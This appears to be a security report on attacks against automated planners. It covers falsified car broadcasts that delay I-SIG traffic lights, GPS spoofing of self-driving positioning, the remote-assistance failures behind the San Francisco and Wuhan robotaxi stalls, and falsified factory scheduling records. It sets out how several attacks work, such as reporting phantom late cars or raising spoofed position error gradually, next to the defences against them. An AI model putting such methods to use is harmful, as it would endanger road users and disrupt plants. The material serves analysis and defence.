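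A traffic-light planner that keeps a light green until the last reported car arrives gives that car far too much influence. Suppose the real cars in one lane need 12 seconds of green, but a false message reports another car that will arrive after 30 seconds. The planner may keep the light green for the whole 30 seconds, waiting for a car that does not exist. If 40 cars are waiting at the other lights, each loses 18 seconds, for a total of 12 minutes.

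Chen and colleagues tried every possible false arrival time and lane in 873 simulated traffic situations. At least one choice increased the delay in 99.9% of them, and the most damaging choices raised total delay by as much as 68.1%. That more than cancels the benefit of I-SIG, because:

(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) ≈ 1.234

Traffic would therefore be about 23% slower than without the system.

Planning further ahead reduces the problem, because the planner can leave a late car for a later green light. But I-SIG has another weakness while many cars do not broadcast messages. It estimates how many of these cars are waiting by finding the furthest car that reports having stopped and assuming that a queue fills the lane up to that point, with one vehicle every 6.56 m. A false report of a car stopped 200 m from the stop line could therefore add about 30 nonexistent cars to an empty lane.

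Trying every option shows the worst case, and the researchers calculated those delays with the planner's own model of traffic. They also ran a more realistic simulation, using the map of a real junction and an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted there. Although the attacker had only the computing power of a laptop, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lanes and blocked traffic going straight on. During the jam, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

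The attacker in this study already understands how the lights choose their timing. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) considered this unrealistic and tested an attacker who had to learn the timing rules from broadcasts. They trained a simple prediction model on 30 hours of simulated traffic. It copied I-SIG so well that total delay rose by only 1.5% when it controlled the lights. An attacker who used the model to choose false messages raised delay by 19% with one imaginary car at a time, and by 23% with up to ten.

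These increases are smaller than the 68.1% in the earlier study, but the two simulations used different junctions and traffic. Huang and colleagues' attacker also tried to change the light timings as much as possible, which is not quite the same as causing the most delay. I-SIG's code is public, so secrecy would protect a commercial system more than it protects I-SIG.

In both studies, safety hardware prevents conflicting lights from turning green together and enforces minimum and maximum green times. The attacker can therefore use false messages to cause delays, but not to send two streams of traffic into each other.

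### Why signed messages can still be false

To defend against false messages, I-SIG's design has each car sign its messages with a digital certificate so that the lights can reject unknown senders. But a signature shows only who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The attacker in both studies uses a genuine car with a valid certificate and changes the reported position and speed before the car signs the message. The car can stay parked at a nearby petrol station during the attack.

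Huang and colleagues compare this attack to players of the phone game Pokémon Go faking their location. The comparison probably makes the attack sound too easy, because a phone owner can install an app, whereas the attacker has to break into the car's radio unit or its internal network. Signing does prevent one car from posing as a hundred different cars, and it gives the operator a certificate to revoke after an attack.

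The operator needs another source of information to check the content of a message. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, proposes using the cameras and laser scanners that some junctions already have. These sensors typically have a range of about 100 m, while the radio messages travel more than 300 m, so an attacker can claim a position beyond the sensors' range.

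The researchers deal with this by working outwards from the cars that the sensors can see. A standard traffic model predicts that a driver will copy the movements of the car in front after a short delay:

follower's position at time t + τ = leader's position at time t − d

Here τ is a reaction time of 1.0 to 1.7 seconds and d is a gap of 6.0 to 9.6 metres. If a distant car reports that it is moving very slowly when the traffic ahead would not slow it down, its reported position increasingly differs from the prediction, and the detector marks the car as suspicious. The detector then runs the signal planner again without that car. A large drop in total delay suggests that the car's messages were causing the problem.

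In simulation, this detected at least 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 7%, and it made no errors when every car was broadcasting. Live detection has to wait a few seconds for more sensor data, but Shen and colleagues say the jam takes about 18 minutes to build up. False alarms matter more if the operator responds by revoking certificates, because an honest driver could lose access. Ignoring the suspicious message for one round of planning would be a milder response. Chen and colleagues also recommend faster roadside computers and planning methods that work better while many cars remain unconnected.

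Cars can also use such messages for their own driving decisions. Vie and colleagues proposed an attack by this route but did not test it. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which false messages destabilised a line of cars using radio to keep their distance from each other.

### How widely connected traffic systems are in use

An attack on traffic lights requires lights that respond to messages from cars, and few cars send them so far. China, one of the larger markets, had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026). Manufacturers fitted the equipment as standard to 344,000 new passenger cars in the first half of the year, or 4.03% of the total. The share among all cars on the road is presumably lower. Chen and colleagues' simulations of partial adoption started at 25%, so they give little indication of what would happen at a junction where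 only one car in 50 sends messages.

Governments plan to increase these numbers. China published a draft standard in July 2026 that would require the equipment in new commercial coaches and lorries after a transition period, and India intends to require it in all new motor vehicles from October 2028. The United States announced a national plan in August 2024 (USDOT, 2024). American Infrastructure's *DOT Calls for Wireless Vehicle Tech on National Highways* lists its targets as 40% of intersections before 2032 and 75% by 2037. One of the larger American projects, in Maricopa County, Arizona, covers 750 intersections but only about 400 vehicles, according to ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*.

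A connected junction is vulnerable to false messages only if its controller uses incoming messages to set the lights. Many roadside units may only send information to cars, such as when a light will change.

### False satellite positions

Every route starts from the vehicle's current position, which usually comes at least partly from satellites. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth, and their signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground (Cockfield, 2026, *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*). A transmitter can drown out the signals (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver calculates a false position (spoofing). Jamming usually leaves the planner without a satellite position, which is easy to notice, but a spoofed position may look normal.

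Interference with satellite positioning is now common. Spider's Web's *Nowa fala ataków na sygnał GPS w Polsce. Nie ufajcie nawigacji* (2026) describes a new wave of it in Poland in July 2026, and Combs's *No direction home* (2026) reports a surge in navigation problems that puts public safety at risk. The best counts come from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month.

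Some GPS interference comes from far beyond the usual range of a ground transmitter. Trans-Port's *Континентальне глушіння GPS* describes research by Todd Humphreys and colleagues, who found at least one burst of interference across Europe on 75 days between January 2019 and April 2026. Radio recordings from Amsterdam and Trondheim in February 2026 matched the path of a Russian early-warning satellite, but the researchers could not establish whether the interference was deliberate. Each burst lasted less than ten seconds. In that time, a self-driving car at 50 km/h travels up to 140 m, a distance it can normally cover using its other sensors.

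Criminals also use spoofing to steal cargo on the roads. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) points to a report of such thefts in the United States. This shows that people outside the military have the equipment and a motive to use it. Neither the thefts nor the aviation figures show that they can mislead a driverless car.

Self-driving cars combine satellite positioning with measurements of wheel rotation and acceleration, and many also compare laser scans of their surroundings with a stored map. A car that relied only on satellites would be easy to mislead. Their software gives more weight to the sources it rates as more precise. In a common method, each source's weight is one divided by the square of its typical error.

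Suppose the satellite position has a typical error of 1 m and the laser position 0.1 m. The laser position gets 100 times as much weight as the satellite position, so a false satellite position 10 m to the side moves the combined estimate by only about 10 cm. But if the car enters a stretch of road with few landmarks and the typical laser error rises to 2 m, the satellite position gets four times as much weight as the laser position, and the same false signal moves the estimate by 8 m. Many systems reject such sudden jumps, so an attacker would have to increase the error gradually.

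*Drift with Devil*, a 2020 study by Shen, Won and colleagues, examined satellite spoofing against the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo. Combining sensors generally made spoofing harder, but the false satellite signal could take over when the software's estimates from its other sources were uncertain. The researchers waited for such a moment and then quickly increased the position error until the car would have left its lane. They tested the attack on recorded sensor data and in simulation, not on a public road, where an attacker would also have to keep the signal aimed at the car and track its real position. Smaller errors can also lead to collisions, as in Roberts and colleagues' overtaking simulations.

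Satellite operators can add signatures to their signals, as Europe's Galileo system does, so that receivers can reject fake navigation data. Signatures don't stop jamming, and an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. A car can counter both by checking its position against cameras, laser scans and wheel speed, as long as those sources are reliable at that moment. It also needs a safe response when its position sources conflict. If it stops, a cheap jammer might be able to halt every nearby car that depends on satellites, so it is safer to slow down and continue on the other sensors until it can pull over.

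## Overloaded remote operators and failed fleet servers

When a driverless car requests remote assistance, the request and the reply travel over a mobile network and through the company's servers. Every car in the fleet relies on the same servers and staff, so if the servers fail or the staff cannot keep up, cars can stop all over a city at once. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when remote staff could not keep up with requests, and in Wuhan in March 2026, where police blamed a system failure. Neither the authorities nor the companies have described either event as an attack.

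### What a car can decide without help

On-board software normally does all the steering, braking and accelerating. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer specific questions from cars rather than watching them continuously. A car can follow or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

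Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven American companies. Some of Waymo's US remote staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo told Markey that this had happened only in training, as Reuters reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

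Fleets also share central systems for routing and navigation. Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) gives this as a reason one fault can stop so many cars. A car that stores its map and route on board could in principle finish a trip without those systems, but it could not receive a new ride or an answer to a question.

Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over, if they cannot contact remote staff in time. A delay because an operator is busy may not trigger that response. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that cars asking for confirmation at a dark traffic light wait until staff respond.

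In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that waits in this way is as autonomous as its maker claims. On the standard engineering scale, a level 4 car has to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require cars to stop safely by themselves when communications or remote assistance fail, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*.

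### The San Francisco power cut

According to Fortune, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, at which vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that they should go. Waymo had introduced this precaution when its service was much smaller.

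Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars had few problems. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests to remote operators rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed them the next day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

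Waymo initially refused to give the regulator the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

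The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of long stops rather than cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage. The total number of stops also includes those caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so the number of long waits at dark lights is unknown. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark light, the cars crossed more than four dark lights for each one.

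A small share of failures still did harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency workers, who are the most likely to need a car moved.

Experts at first suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile service and disconnected the cars from their remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Tech Brew also mentions a failed mobile network. Waymo's filing attributes the long waits to the volume of requests and does not mention lost mobile service. Both could have contributed, since a car would wait in the same place whether the answer was late or could not get through.

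### How a small staff falls behind

A simple example shows how quickly a queue of this kind can form. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe Waymo. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each car asks one question every two hours, and an operator needs 30 seconds to answer. The cars send 500 questions an hour, which occupy about four operators:

500 × 30 seconds = 15,000 seconds ≈ 4.2 hours of work per hour

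If a power cut makes each car send a question every ten minutes, the company receives 6,000 questions an hour and needs 50 operators to answer them. Twenty operators, nearly five times as many as it usually needs, can answer only 2,400 an hour. The backlog at first grows by 3,600 questions an hour, or one every second.

With only 1,000 cars, the backlog cannot keep growing at that rate, because waiting cars ask no new questions. The 20 operators answer 40 questions a minute, and each answered car drives for ten minutes before asking again. The queue therefore settles with 400 cars driving and 600 waiting, and each car waits 15 minutes for an answer. Most of this queue forms within the first half hour.

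| Driving time between questions | Operators | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | About 4 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 20 | 200 | 5 minutes |

Halving the number of questions gets as many cars moving as doubling the staff, although each waiting car is stuck for longer. Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of questions. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars more context at traffic lights that are out, so they need confirmation less often. It has also added an alert for when these requests rise suddenly, so that managers can act sooner than they did in December.

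The example's staffing level is realistic, since 70 people for 3,000 cars is about 23 per 1,000. But Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of operators to cars in service, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge each company could handle.

The order in which operators answer requests also affects delays. Smith noticed that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. If an operator first answers a car at the back of a jam, that car still cannot move, and the operator has lost 30 seconds in which they could have freed the car in front. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would.

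### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. Some stopped in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides, according to Tech Brew. Other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours because they were afraid to step into the traffic.

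Help was unreliable. One passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an employee within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another told reporters that the system repeatedly cut off calls from the button and that reaching customer service took more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Police made a preliminary finding of a system failure but did not say which system. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's publication that so many simultaneous stops more likely came from a breakdown in communication with the company's servers than from the driving software. 凤凰网科技 calls the outage a failure of the cloud system but names no source. An unnamed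 industry source suggested that the cars had stopped after a safety self-check. These explanations are compatible, because losing contact with a server could cause a car to fail such a check.

The passenger who heard the message also said that his car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded. If this single account is accurate, at least his car could still drive, so the fault may have been in the decision to stop and wait rather than in the steering or brakes.

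A Wuhan transport official said in April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily, although riders in some outer districts had been able to order cars again since August. Without a published cause, outsiders cannot tell whether the failure could happen again or whether someone could cause it deliberately.

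The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles in April, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities, although Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were operating normally. Regulators finished a safety review of the whole industry in late June and then gradually resumed licensing in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). An attacker who wanted to harm the industry might value such a pause more than the traffic jam.

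### Causing such a failure from outside

To repeat the San Francisco failure, an attacker would have to confuse hundreds of cars at about the same time. One dark junction or misplaced cone leads to a few questions for remote operators at most, and customers who order cars to one street, as in the ride-request prank, can gather only as many cars as they order. Turning off the traffic lights across a third of a city would mean sabotaging the power grid or breaking into the system that controls them. Either would be a serious attack even without the stalled robotaxis, which could make it worse by blocking repair crews and ambulances.

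Waymo's blackout marker reduces this risk but makes its cars rely on one more outside input. A false marker should make little difference if the cameras show that the light is working. If the light is out, a marker could make cars less likely to request help, so Waymo has to control who can set it.

Cutting communications requires less preparation on a small scale. Someone with a jammer could block mobile signals around a junction and cut off every car in range from its remote staff. If those cars pulled over as designed, the damage would be minor. A citywide loss would require a failure in the mobile network or the company's servers. A company can guard against a network failure by using several mobile networks, but this does not help if its servers are down.

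An attacker could also slow the connection without cutting it. The companies reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds to Markey's office, though Tesla did not provide its figures. The report cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay hardly matters when a stopped car is waiting for advice, but a car driven remotely at Tesla's 10 mph limit would travel 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

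Breaking into a company's servers could affect the most cars. There is good precedent in ordinary connected cars. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek disabled the transmission of a moving Jeep over its mobile connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024 Sam Curry and other researchers disclosed flaws in Kia's online systems that let them locate, unlock and start cars knowing only the number plate. Kia repaired the flaws. Neither case involved a planner or a robotaxi, but the second shows that a fault in a company's web services can expose many cars without an attack on the cars themselves.

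Attackers could also reach a whole fleet through software updates. Waymo's construction-zone update in June 2026 reached 3,871 cars in about two weeks, and a malicious update could spread just as widely if the cars accepted it. Carmakers therefore sign updates digitally, and the car rejects any with an invalid signature. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, divides the signing between several keys and keeps some of them offline, so an intruder who takes over one server cannot install whatever they like. A company can also send each update to a few cars first, which limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

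The advice from remote staff needs protection too. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* points out that an assurance that outsiders cannot drive a car remotely does not rule out tampering with the guidance it receives. A dishonest employee, or someone with a stolen employee login, would not need to break into the car's connection to do this.

Markey's office is particularly concerned about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce. It argues that foreign laws, rather than American cybersecurity rules, may apply to them. Waymo replies that it checks all remote staff for criminal records and driving history, and it assigns more complex tasks, such as coordinating with emergency services, to a team based only in the United States. Markey's report does not cite any case of a remote worker abusing their access.

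Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. This casts doubt on all seven companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The worker's error was not an attack, but the car's own software should have rejected the advice and did not.

A car that reliably rejected dangerous advice could still be vulnerable to denial of service. It could refuse an instruction to drive past a school bus because that conflicts with what its cameras show, but an instruction to keep waiting looks safe in almost any situation. An intruder who wanted only to block traffic could tell every car to keep waiting, or send no answer at all.

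## Factory scheduling: false records and compromised software

A factory scheduler usually has only the plant's records to go on, and a false record can look just like a true one. A driverless car, by contrast, can compare advice from its remote staff with what its own cameras show.

### How software computes a schedule

In *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, Maggi and Pogliani draw the layers of factory software as a pyramid. At the top, enterprise resource planning (ERP) software handles orders, purchases and deliveries over weeks and months. Below it, the manufacturing execution system (MES) covers the coming hours and days. Further down, controllers run individual machines and react within fractions of a second.

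To build a schedule, the software breaks each order into steps and looks up which machine does each step and how long it takes. For example, if a paint booth needs 60 minutes to set up and 1.5 minutes per part, an order for 200 parts takes 60 + 200 × 1.5 = 360 minutes, or six hours. The software then checks whether the material is in stock or on its way, and when each machine is free. It must also account for working hours. The documentation for Apache OFBiz, an open-source business system, gives the example of a ten-hour job on a machine that runs eight hours a day. A schedule that ignores closing time will give the wrong finish time for that job and the wrong start times for the jobs waiting behind it.

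The scheduler then searches for a good order of work. Depending on the plant, that may mean as few late deliveries as possible or less time spent changing tools. A common goal is a short "makespan", the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last.

### One false number

Suppose three jobs each have to go through a cutter and then a paint booth, and each machine handles one job at a time.

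| Job | Hours on the cutter | Hours in the paint booth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 |

The booth can start a job only when the cutter has finished it and the previous job has left the booth, so for each job:

end of painting = max(end of its cutting, end of painting the previous job) + its painting time

For two machines in a row, Johnson's rule always gives an order that finishes all the jobs in the shortest possible time. The scheduler finds the smallest number in the table and places that job as early as possible if the number is a cutting time, or as late as possible if it is a painting time. The scheduler then removes the job from the table and repeats the process. Here C goes first because it needs only one hour of cutting, B goes last because it needs only two hours of painting, and A goes between them. The booth starts at hour 1 and works without a break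 until hour 13. No order can finish sooner, because the booth has 12 hours of work and nothing to paint during the first hour.

Now suppose the database wrongly lists C as needing seven hours on the cutter. Johnson's rule then gives the order A, C, B. The booth stands idle for three hours while the cutter works on A, and the last job finishes at hour 15, so the work takes 15% longer.

| Record in the database | Order | Forecast finish | Actual finish |
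|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | C, A, B | 13 hours | 13 hours |
| C needs 7 hours of cutting | A, C, B | 17 hours | 15 hours |
| C needs 3.5 hours of cutting | A, C, B | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| A needs 0.5 hours of cutting | A, C, B | 12.5 hours | 15 hours |

All three false records cause the same delay, but a manager would see a different result in each case. With the seven-hour record, the team finishes two hours ahead of the forecast and appears to have done well. With the 3.5-hour record, the forecast is exactly right. Only the record that makes a job look shorter than it is leads to a missed deadline that someone might investigate.

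An attacker also gains nothing here by exaggerating, because any cutting time above three hours for C gives the same order. The 15-hour figure assumes that workers start each job as soon as its machine is free. If they strictly follow the timetable based on the seven-hour record, the cutter waits until hour 10 to start B, and the work takes the full 17 hours.

### From the database to the shop floor

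Several people have a chance to notice a false processing time. A production planner may see the new schedule and remember that C took an hour last week. The cutter's operator will certainly notice when a job planned for seven hours is done in one, but may just start the next job without telling anyone. The MES then stores the actual time in the same system as the false one, where somebody would have to compare the two to find the error.

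Other false records come to light in other places.

| False record | Effect on the schedule | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Material in stock that isn't there | The job cannot start on time | A worker finds an empty shelf |
| Material missing that is there | The plant postpones the job or buys more | The next stock count |
| Broken machine listed as working | The scheduler sends it jobs | The operator, at once |
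| Working machine listed as broken | Other machines get its jobs | Someone asks why it is idle |

False records that make the plant look better than it is tend to be discovered quickly, because somebody tries to use the missing material or the broken machine. Those that make it look worse can last longer, because the schedule steers people away from the material or machine that would reveal the error. The false traffic jams in navigation apps could last for the same reason, since the apps routed drivers away from the clear roads.

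False records also resemble everyday events. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) studies how to repair a schedule after a job turns out longer or shorter than planned, a customer cancels or adds a job, or a machine fails. It notes that practitioners often face such changes. A planner who sees a changed processing time therefore has little reason to suspect an attack.

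Software can reject implausible values. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) describes a mathematical version in which an adversary can change one job's processing time, but only within a lower and an upper limit. In the example, an upper limit of six hours for cutting would block the seven-hour record but accept the 3.5-hour one, which does the same damage. Limits for each product, based on its own past times, would work better.

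### Experiments with false production data

Maggi and Pogliani tested false records on real equipment in 2020. The production line, used for teaching and research at Politecnico di Milano, made toy mobile phones at seven stations. Its manufacturing execution system (MES) did not check who had changed the database or whether the records made sense. When the researchers changed a stored work instruction, the line drilled a hole on the wrong side of the phone. When they entered a value that the drilling station did not recognise, the station reported an error and blocked production.

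The experiment is good evidence that machines will act on a false record, but weaker evidence about access, because the researchers started from inside the system. They write that remote ways into such systems are "relatively unlikely" at present, although closer links between office and factory networks would create more of them. They changed what a machine did, not the order of the jobs, so the experiment did not measure delays from a bad schedule. A camera further down the line that could catch a misplaced hole would not detect that a well-made phone had left the line two hours late.

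False data can also spoil a product at a later stage than the one where an attacker enters it. *GLHAD* (2023) considers production lines in which each stage adjusts its work to data from the one before. A false measurement may have no visible effect at the stage where it is entered, and an attacker who knows the process can design it to pass the checks there. *GLHAD* proposes a method that examines all the stages together to detect the false data and locate its source at the same time.

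Vie and colleagues did not test their proposed attack on a chemical plant's records. In the nearest experiment, the attacker targets the schedule from outside the plant. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, simulated factories that use electricity to make metals and chemicals. These plants can save money by producing more when power is cheap, so their schedulers need a forecast of the next day's prices. The researchers trained a neural network to make that forecast from German market data, then falsified its inputs, such as the expected output of wind and solar farms.

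In a comparison of two attacks, one pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. The other, a "mirror" attack, tried to invert the day's prices so that expensive hours looked cheap. The mirror attack produced a forecast error only a third to a half as large, but it cost the factories much more.

Suppose a plant can run an extra batch in either of two hours, when electricity costs €40 or €100 per megawatt-hour. If a false forecast lowers both prices by €30, the plant still runs the batch in the cheaper hour and loses nothing. If the forecast swaps the two prices, the plant runs it in the more expensive hour and pays €60 more per megawatt-hour. False data harms a schedule only when it changes which option ranks best, which is also why the false cutting time mattered only once it rose above A's three hours.

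The table gives Kortmann and Cramer's results for the mirror attack in one month, November 2024. The percentages are shares of the saving.

| Process | Saving from flexible scheduling | Lost when changes are hard to notice | Lost when changes are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
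| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

Attacks that were hard to notice therefore left more than 90% of the saving intact. Large changes to the data could eliminate the saving, and the aluminium plant would then have done better to ignore prices altogether. But Kortmann and Cramer judged which attacks were hard to notice by looking at graphs of the falsified data, and did not test whether plant staff would notice them. The hydrogen plant's loss of €40,900 is only about 0.6% of its monthly power bill, so its accountants might miss it too.

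The simulated attacker knew every detail of the forecasting model, which a real attacker rarely would. But the researchers expect that someone could design a more damaging attack than their simple mirror. In summer, solar power makes midday electricity so reliably cheap that the attack could not easily reverse the price pattern, and even large changes left the plant with a saving.

### Insiders and suppliers

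A well-documented case of falsified production records comes from a maker of high-voltage power supplies on Long Island, New York. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Software Programmer Pleads Guilty To Hacking Into Network*, Michael Meneses had developed and customised the company's software for purchasing, stock control and production planning. He resigned after the company passed him over for promotion. Before leaving, he secretly collected his colleagues' passwords, and in early 2012 he used them to log in from home and from a hotel.

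Meneses changed a database so that the date appeared to be March instead of February, and the company could no longer process routine transactions. He emptied a table of purchase orders, which stopped staff from turning internal requests into orders to suppliers. He also deleted a line of code from the program that calculated job costs, so the company miscalculated them. Prosecutors put the damage at over $90,000.

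Two of these three changes blocked people's work and were bound to attract attention, so only the false costs could have passed for normal results. Closing Meneses's account did little to protect the company, since he had other people's passwords. Paper maker Georgia-Pacific had a similar problem when a system administrator left in 2014. *Former employee hacked paper maker Georgia-Pacific and caused $1m damage* (Paganini, 2017) reports that his remote connection still worked and that he used it to get into the company's servers.

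Suppliers can affect a schedule without any such break-in. If a steel supplier's system reports that Monday's delivery will come on Thursday, the scheduler postpones every job that needs the steel. An intruder in the supplier's network could send that message through the normal channel, and the factory's own security would have no reason to block it. The factory would discover the false report when the steel arrived on Monday, but by then it may have rearranged the week's work. Phoning the supplier before making any large change to the schedule would prevent most of the harm.

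Companies that provide software and computer services have deeper access. Some makers of industrial software distribute add-ins through online stores, and Maggi and Pogliani showed that a malicious add-in could take over the computer on which engineers program the machines. A flaw in a widely used MES exposes every plant that runs the product and has not yet installed the patch.

### The DELMIA Apriso flaws

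That happened in 2025 with DELMIA Apriso, an MES from the French company Dassault Systèmes. Manufacturers use it to manage production, scheduling and warehouse work, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Alerts to Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in DELMIA Apriso by Dassault Systèmes*. The German technology site heise reports in *Patch Now! Attacks on DELMIA Apriso Observed* that the German car industry uses Apriso.

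CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added one Apriso flaw on 11 September 2025 (NIST, *CVE-2025-5086*) and two more on 28 October.

| Date listed | What an attacker could gain | Repair available since |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | Ability to run their own code, without a login | 2 June 2025 |
| 28 October 2025 | Privileged access to the application | 4 August 2025 |
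| 28 October 2025 | Ability to run their own code | 4 August 2025 |

All three flaws affected Apriso releases from 2020 to 2025. Field Effect's *CISA warns of exploited flaw in DELMIA Apriso manufacturing software* (2025) adds that companies often connect Apriso to their ERP software and to the systems that supervise machines. Apriso manages the records used for scheduling, so an intruder with privileged access could presumably read and change them. Whether the intruder could also control the machines would depend on how each plant had connected them.

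Much less is known about what the attackers did. heise wrote in October that the extent and course of the attacks were unclear. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, treats CISA's listing as a sign of successful exploitation with 80% confidence, and lists use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown". None of the notices mentions a victim, a stopped plant or an altered schedule. The listings are therefore strong evidence that attackers tried to get into scheduling software and that at least some probably succeeded, but they are not evidence that anyone falsified plans.

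Each repair had been available for about three months when CISA issued its warning. Factories are often slow to install updates, because an update can mean stopping production and testing everything that depends on the software. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited DELMIA Factory Software Vulnerabilities* reports that US federal agencies were ordered to install the October repairs within three weeks. The order did not bind private manufacturers. A company that cannot update at once can take the MES off the public internet, so that only someone who already has a way into the network can reach it.

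### Why factories stopped in 2025 and 2026

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, sent workers home from its English factories on 31 August 2025 after a cyberattack. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) says the company responded by "proactively shutting down our systems", which severely disrupted production and sales. Three weeks later, JLR extended the stoppage until at least 1 October, according to AP News' *Jaguar Land Rover says a shutdown will continue* (2025).

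The shutdown affected planning directly. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR shuts IT systems, halts UK plant production after cyberattack* reports that JLR lost its real-time coordination with suppliers and logistics companies. A car plant cannot run for long without information about incoming parts, even if every robot on the line works. CIR Magazine's *Cyber attack halts production at Jaguar Land Rover* adds that the incident also affected operations in Slovakia, Brazil and India. JLR did not confirm in those first weeks whether the attackers had used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and it reported no altered production records. The public record supports a precautionary shutdown and gives no sign of falsified plans.

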